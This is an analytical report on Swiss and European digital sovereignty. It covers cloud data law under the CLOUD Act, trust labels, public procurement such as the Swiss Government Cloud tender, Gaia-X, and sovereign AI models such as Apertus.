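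*Nutzung externer Cloud-Dienste*, by the canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner (Datenschutzbeauftragte des Kantons Zürich), allows public bodies to give data covered by special secrecy duties, such as medical secrecy, to a provider subject to the CLOUD Act only if a technical measure rules out disclosure. Encryption meets this test if the public body manages the keys. A 2022 guide by the commissioner also describes contracts in which the supplier holds the key and promises to use it only with the customer's consent. Such a promise helps protect against careless staff, but it does not override an American warrant. The guide refers cloud customers to separate rules on the CLOUD Act.

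### Do trust labels help?

In an interview published on 7 March 2022, Ghernaouti doubted that "cloud confidence" labels guarantee sovereignty when they cover foreign providers. She also asked who checks the certifiers, and gave SecNumCloud, the label of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, as an example. Version 3.2 of SecNumCloud, dated the next day, addresses much of her objection.

Since that version, a provider must have its head office in the European Union and keep customer data there. A shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the company, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39%. Outside subcontractors must not have the technical means to obtain the data. The Swiss or French subsidiary of an American cloud company therefore cannot qualify. A provider with its head office in Geneva cannot qualify either, which limits the label's use as a model for Switzerland.

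The SecNumCloud label does not require European software. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales, built a service for the label on Google's cloud technology. S3NS runs the service and controls access to the data, but it still needs Google's updates. Ghernaouti is right here that a label is not the same as complete control, but her broader complaint about industry regulating itself fits poorly because ANSSI, which issues the label, is a state agency.

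In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government calls it essential that state bodies use services with the SecNumCloud label when they put particularly sensitive data on a commercial cloud. A 2024 law includes this principle, but the decree needed to give it full effect was still missing, according to an Assemblée nationale report.

### May Swiss authorities use foreign clouds?

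In November 2025, privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection commissioners, issued a resolution on international software services. It covers services that handle sensitive personal data or data under a legal duty of secrecy, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations. Under the resolution, public bodies may use these services only if they encrypt the data themselves and the provider has no access to the key, heise online reports in *Switzerland*. The commissioners argue that most services do not offer such encryption and that authorities can hardly check whether global companies keep their promises.

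Most online software has to read the data it works on, so datenrecht.ch says the condition amounts to a ban for such data. The condition is stricter than privatim's *Merkblatt Cloud-spezifische Risiken und Massnahmen* (2022), which allowed outsourcing unless a secrecy rule forbade it in the specific context. The resolution is not law, and the canton of Glarus did not support it, but It's FOSS notes in *Swiss Data Protection Group Says US Cloud Giants Can't Meet Privacy Standards* that agencies typically follow privatim.

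Two months earlier, the Lausanne lawyers Métille and Percassi (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Les collectivités publiques face à l'externalisation informatique*. They argue that data protection law allows a public body to use a cloud provider under a suitable contract, provided that no secrecy duty forbids it, and they find that official secrecy no longer forbids it. Since January 2023, an authority's outside helpers, as well as its officials, have faced up to three years in prison under the criminal code for revealing secrets. The Federal Council proposed the change so that the administration could use outside IT companies. A provider is therefore bound by the same secrecy as officials, and an authority does not commit an offence by sharing data with it.

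For transfers to the United States, they rely on the Swiss-U.S. Data Privacy Framework. Since September 2024, Switzerland has recognised companies certified under it as adequately protecting personal data. They also reject a 2022 opinion in which the federal data protection commissioner appeared to treat the mere possibility of access through Microsoft's American parent company as a transfer abroad.

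The lawyers have the better argument about what Swiss law permits, because parliament changed the criminal code for this purpose. datenrecht.ch is also right that privatim does not explain why theoretical access by a foreign government already violates rights, and that a general ban would be a matter for the legislature. But permission to share data with a provider does not stop the provider from obeying an American court. Karin Keller-Sutter, then justice minister, conceded in 2022 that Switzerland might find it hard in practice to enforce its criminal law against a provider abroad. The framework's safeguards rest partly on an executive order, which a president can revoke. Métille and Percassi therefore go too far when they say the framework has made the debate about CLOUD Act transfers pointless.

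Cantonal rules also differ. Fribourg lets public bodies outsource sensitive or secret data only if the provider cannot read it. Jura and Neuchâtel require contractors to process personal data in Switzerland unless this is impossible or disproportionately expensive. Processing data in Switzerland would not prevent a provider's American parent company from being ordered to hand it over, but under Fribourg's rule the parent could not supply sensitive or secret data in readable form.

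Bär & Karrer recommend deciding case by case, weighing how likely access is and how much harm it would cause. They accept that even one disclosure of intelligence or diplomatic papers could be serious, and suggest keeping such material on an authority's own machines. Some rules for health data are already stricter. Switzerland's electronic patient record must be stored in the country and subject to Swiss law. In February 2026 the Federal Office of Public Health invited bids for SwissHDS, a health-data infrastructure, on the condition that no component depend technically or legally on a foreign jurisdiction.

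## What does she want Switzerland and Europe to do, and is it feasible?

The condition that the Federal Office of Public Health set for SwissHDS resembles something Ghernaouti had asked for four years earlier. In the Infomaniak interview of March 2022, she proposed that:

- public tenders should not set conditions that only American or Chinese multinationals can meet, except on specific points that the buyer can justify;
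- public bodies should avoid the tech giants, particularly in health, education and defence;
- public funding for education, research and local business should go mainly to organisations committed to the country's digital sovereignty, with checks on how they spend it;
- a start-up that has taken public money might have to repay it if a non-European multinational buys the company;
- security and sovereignty should guide investment in the cloud, ahead of economics.

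She gives no budget or timetable, though she expects good investment to let Swiss and European companies build competitive services "in a short space of time". She describes the suppliers she prefers sometimes as "Swiss" and sometimes as "European". A French cloud would apparently satisfy her, but a Swiss office that used it would still depend on French law and politics.

A year earlier, Ghernaouti had called for restraint in *Au-delà de la cybersécurité des défis civilisationnels* (2021), an essay for the French cybersecurity forum CyberCercle. She argues that "business as usual" digital growth makes society more dependent and more fragile. At worst, a country could collapse without an enemy attacking it. At best, later generations would ask how to abandon digital technology, as people now ask how to abandon nuclear power. She wants a middle way between digitising everything and rejecting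 digital technology. Much of the essay is about mining, electronic waste and electricity use, and she warns that more efficient equipment can backfire if people feel less guilty and use it more.

Restraint is the only one of her remedies that reduces dependence on every supplier, including local ones. A hospital that can still admit patients on paper is better prepared for a failure at either Amazon or Infomaniak. But she does not say in the essay which digital uses to give up. Restraint is also hard to reconcile with her later call for investment in local clouds, which also need customers and electricity.

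### Can a state prefer local suppliers?

Her proposal on tenders is the easiest to carry out. A buyer only has to drop requirements it does not need, such as data centres on three continents, and foreign companies can still bid.

Avoiding the giants altogether is legally harder. Switzerland and the United States have both signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which obliges each to treat the other's suppliers like its own for the contracts it covers. China has not joined. The agreement's exceptions for national security and for measures necessary to protect health may allow some of what Ghernaouti wants in defence and hospitals, but it has no similar exception for schools. She does not discuss these rules in the interview.

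A company's nationality is also difficult to define. The holders of the federal cloud contracts include Microsoft Suisse Sàrl and Alibaba.com (Europe) Limited, so a preference for companies registered in Europe would cover them too. The buyer would have to check who owns and controls each bidder.

The European Union scored bidders on sovereignty in its 180-million-euro cloud tender. A partnership with an American hyperscaler lowered a bidder's score but did not exclude it, according to *EUR 180 Million for Sovereign Cloud* by VSHN, a Swiss hosting company that would benefit if such criteria spread. Massow (2026) reports in *Germany's Stack Goes Live* that in May 2026 the German government awarded a 250-million-euro AI cloud contract to two consortia that include no American hyperscaler. The suppliers include T-Systems, SAP and StackIT, the cloud business of the group that owns Lidl. Large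 governments can therefore find European bidders for large contracts, although these are not the small local firms that Infomaniak had in mind.

The repayment rule would recover money more reliably than it would keep technology in Europe. A start-up that had received two million francs and sold for 100 million would repay 2% of the sale price, which is unlikely to stop the sale. A heavier penalty would deter more buyers, but it would also deter investors who hope to sell their shares one day. Israel accepts that trade-off, and a company there that moves state-funded know-how abroad can owe several times its original grants.

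### What the federal government and parliament have done

For its November 2025 report, the Federal Council checked how well the federal administration controls its digital resources. It concluded that offices know which resources they use and how important each one is. But they do not yet assess political and legal risks systematically, and they lack a set of measures to reduce those risks.

The Federal Council's four measures all concern a working group drawn from several departments. The first sets up the group until the end of 2027 and requires an annual report. The second makes the group responsible for tracking and coordinating the government's work on sovereignty. The third requires it to identify security and foreign-policy risks and to give information-security officers tools for assessing them. The fourth calls for ways to keep data available and confidential, including changes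 to Swiss law and international agreements. The government particularly wants other states to accept that state immunity, which shields one state from another's courts, covers official data stored abroad.

These measures create neither a preference nor a fund for Swiss suppliers. The Federal Council rejects general self-sufficiency because Switzerland has a small home market and high wages, and lacks some of the raw materials computers require. The Council also concedes that no contract or technical measure can stop a provider from suspending its service. Its basic security rules let the provider hold the encryption key so that functions such as joint document editing work.

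Some practical steps go further. Since January 2024, a federal law has required the government to publish the source code of software it develops or commissions. The Federal Chancellery has also studied open-source office programs as an emergency fallback for sensitive data. It's FOSS's *Switzerland's Federal Government is Replacing Microsoft on 3,000 Computers* describes a civilian pilot and a plan by the army's Cyber Command to replace Microsoft 365 by October 2026 with openDesk, an open-source office suite developed for the German government. Of the three fields Ghernaouti names, Swiss authorities have moved closest to her position in defence and health.

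In September 2026 the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, passed a motion for a sovereign digital infrastructure by 126 votes to 66, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil national approuve le projet d’infrastructure numérique souveraine* (2026). The Council of States had already approved it by 31 to 11. The government must now propose a law that would let it co-finance and supervise such an infrastructure with the cantons, research institutes and companies. The infrastructure would include a cloud service, and the motion's supporters want private companies to benefit as well as public offices.

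This is the closest step so far to the "strong political decision" Ghernaouti called for. But the motion provides no money, and the National Council's security committee had backed it by only 13 votes to 12. The minority feared high, unpredictable costs and delays to existing projects. The Federal Council also opposed it, arguing that current law and projects already covered part of it. Co-financing would raise a problem Ghernaouti identifies in public-private partnerships, where the state often carries the risk while the companies take the profit.

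### The Swiss Government Cloud

The largest test of her ideas on procurement is the Swiss Government Cloud, which will replace a federal platform that is nearly obsolete. According to the Bundesrat, the tender has these three tiers:

| Tier | Where the data is | Suppliers | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud with global reach | Not limited to Switzerland | Two | 2 billion francs |
| Public cloud with stricter data rules | Only in Switzerland | Two | 2 billion francs |
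| Private cloud | In federal data centres | One | 3 billion francs |

The seven billion francs are a ceiling over 14 years, and the government pays only for what it uses. The ceiling still averages 500 million francs a year, about 23 times the yearly average allowed under the 2021 award, partly because cantons and municipalities may also use the new cloud.

The design meets some of Ghernaouti's objections. It requires global reach in only one tier, whereas the 2021 tender required it of every bidder. A company can win only one tier, so Microsoft, for example, could not win all three. But the official announcement does not require Swiss or European ownership in any tier, so other American companies could still win the second and third. Storing the data in Switzerland would not remove their parent companies' obligations under the CLOUD Act.

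The entry conditions are harder to defend by her standard. Waldvogel (2026), who co-wrote a position paper on sovereignty for Digitale Gesellschaft, says that two categories require revenue above 500 million and that bidders may not form consortia. He concludes that probably only American companies can apply. That seems too strong if the threshold means total revenue, because Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecoms company, and France's OVHcloud both exceed it. But Infomaniak is far too small to qualify alone and, unlike the winners of the German contract, could not bid with others. A revenue threshold can show that a supplier is able to finance a large project, but that does not explain why several companies may not meet it together.

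Bilanz's *Die Swiss Government Cloud löst sich in Luft auf* (2026) reports similar complaints from politicians and the industry. The government replies that the tender is open to all suppliers and prescribes no particular technology. It is too early to say who is right about the outcome, because companies can apply for admission until about 19 December 2026 and the awards are due in late summer 2027.

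Money and demand could also weaken the project's contribution to sovereignty. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the Swiss Government Cloud key project* (2025) puts the cost of setting it up at 319.4 million francs from 2025 to 2032, excluding what federal offices will pay to use the cloud and move their applications. The auditors found that nobody had yet shown the project to be good value for the Confederation as a whole. Offices did not have to use it, and their estimates suggested they would use public clouds more. The project's managers also expected serious questions about whether sovereignty measures were feasible and affordable. Ghernaouti would put sovereignty before economics, but offices with fixed budgets would still have to pay to move their applications.

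### Gaia-X

Gaia-X was Europe's best-known attempt to reduce this dependence together. The French and German governments launched it in 2019 and 2020 to develop common standards for connecting the clouds of many providers. If providers describe their services in the same way and the services can exchange data, customers should find it easier to combine them or to leave one. Gaia-X does not run its own cloud.

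In 2022 Ghernaouti said that Gaia-X was progressing, but worried about the pressure that Huawei, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft exerted on its board. She cited the French cloud company Scaleway, one of the 22 founding members, which had announced its departure in November 2021. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, complained of a "structural imbalance" in the working groups and feared that they would serve companies that were already dominant. Scaleway competes with those companies, so it was not neutral, but its complaint is plausible. Gaia-X reserved board seats for companies with European headquarters but let foreign companies join the groups that prepared its standards, and large companies can send more engineers to such groups than small ones can.

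Gaia-X is still an association in Brussels that writes rules and software for checking whether services meet its criteria. Industrial data-sharing projects, such as Catena-X in the car industry, have drawn on its work. The hyperscalers did not simply take it over, since its strictest label is reserved for European providers. But standards make it easier to move to a European cloud only if one with enough capacity exists, and Gaia-X was never going to supply that capacity.

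### Apertus and Mistral

Digital independence is harder to achieve in AI than in office software because a country needs expensive chips as well as programmers. Switzerland's main attempt is Apertus, a language model that the federal institutes of technology in Lausanne and Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers published the weights, code, training methods and details of the data, so outsiders can run the model and study how it was made. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages. At its release, it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024 and well below the best models available.

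The developers trained Apertus on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer with Nvidia chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* puts the cost of Alps at around 100 million francs and reports another 20 million through 2028 for the research programme that includes Apertus. Operation and energy cost about 10 million more a year.

In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Mistral, a private French company, had released the weights of Large 4, a much larger model with a trillion parameters. Larger models are harder to run independently because they need more memory. At one byte per parameter, the larger Apertus model needs about 70 gigabytes and could just fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes. Large 4 would need about 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 such chips, before counting the memory it uses while working.

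| Source of dependence | Apertus | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the model | Users can keep running their copy | Users can keep running their copy |
| A foreign government demands users' data from the developer | No data to hand over if users run the model themselves | The same |
| Outsiders cannot check how the developer trained the model | Largely solved | Remains if Mistral keeps its data private, as it has before |
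| Users need a better version | Depends on Swiss public funding | Depends on a French company and its investors, some of them American |
| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia, and many more of them |

The last row is the most serious for both. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, including Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before the main limits applied, but Switzerland had no say in either decision. Under an export ban, chips already in a Swiss data centre would keep working, but the country would fall behind as its machines aged.

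Swiss public institutions develop the open-source AI model Apertus, but its funding is small and temporary. The Federal Chancellery raised a weaker objection when Swissinfo asked about sovereign AI. It said that open-source models such as Apertus add no stability because volunteers around the world maintain them, which describes Apertus poorly. Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI centre, said that much larger investments were needed and that control of the whole supply chain was "completely impossible" for Switzerland. Alexander Ilic, head of ETH Zurich's AI centre, expected the country to need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years.

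Ilic's forecast is also hard to reconcile with the restraint Ghernaouti urged in 2021. A country could stay closer to her essay by using only smaller models for translation, summaries and searches of official documents, tasks Apertus can already help with. It would then have to rely on foreign models for the most demanding work or do without them. Her optimism about quick local development concerned the cloud and predated ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to read it as a forecast about AI. Swiss researchers did build a usable model quickly, but building one that competes with the best would take far more money.

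David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London propose that countries share data, computers and research in a federation of national AI systems. This fits Ghernaouti's wish to bring Swiss and European organisations together, and it would spread the cost among countries, which a purely Swiss programme cannot do. The partners would still need to agree on who gets computing time first in a crisis.

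### Local suppliers or open software?

Switzerland's main business federation, economiesuisse, thinks the debate puts too much weight on where suppliers come from. Its April 2026 position paper, *La Suisse digitale*, defines sovereignty as the ability to make one's own decisions and manage risks. An organisation gains this by employing skilled people, knowing what it needs and using several suppliers. The federation warns that excluding leading foreign technology could make the country less secure, and that a state that invests in local alternatives may back inefficient ones. It also insists on strict compliance with WTO procurement rules.

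Ghernaouti's critic economiesuisse partly agrees with her, since it accepts national control over defence and other core state functions and supports the Swiss Government Cloud. She has a good answer on skills, which is that contracts with local companies train specialists and keep them in the country. On cost, she argues that a cheap offer becomes expensive once the customer cannot leave, but she gives no figures for what a local service would cost. She does not answer the argument for diversification. That argument is weak where suppliers come from the same country, as four of the five current federal suppliers do, because they share a political risk. economiesuisse also concedes that each additional supplier adds expense and security work.

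The Swiss chapter of the Internet Society, an organisation that promotes an open internet, criticises the preference for local suppliers. Its paper *The state of discussions on digital sovereignty in Switzerland and Europe* rejects replacing dependence on American and Chinese giants with dependence on European ones. A domestic company can lock customers in too, and it can move abroad, go bankrupt or be sold to a foreign investor. The chapter wants local infrastructure and expertise, but combined with open standards and a firm commitment to open-source software. It belongs to a consortium that promotes such software, so it has a stake in this advice.

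Ghernaouti partly anticipates the objection. She warns that closed software leaves a customer with no choice, and her repayment rule addresses foreign takeovers. But she does not require open source for public contracts, and repayment would not give a public office control of software whose owner had changed.

Digitale Gesellschaft's position paper, *La souveraineté numérique* (Sommer, Mandelz and colleagues, 2025), argues that local specialists should be able to operate and adapt the key parts of Switzerland's digital infrastructure without foreign help if necessary. It does not demand that Switzerland build or run all of that infrastructure itself. It recommends that public buyers give priority to open components that they can replace, and that cloud services follow common standards so that customers can switch providers. Using open software also partly answers the objection about scale,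 since a small country can share the work of maintaining it with others.

A Swiss town might buy a document archive from a local company that an American competitor later takes over. If the software is closed, the town has to accept the new owner or pay to move, but if it is open source, the town can hire another company to run the same program. Open code does not protect the documents if the town runs the program on Amazon's servers and Amazon can read the files. The town needs both software it can take elsewhere and an operator it can trust, so Ghernaouti's approach and the open-source one work better together. Sommer and colleagues also call for economic support for companies that offer sovereign solutions, which is close to Ghernaouti's proposal.

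The Swiss Government Cloud tender follows this advice only in part. The government promises open-source software in the middle tier, but Waldvogel says open source is not a criterion for the private cloud, which will hold the most sensitive data.
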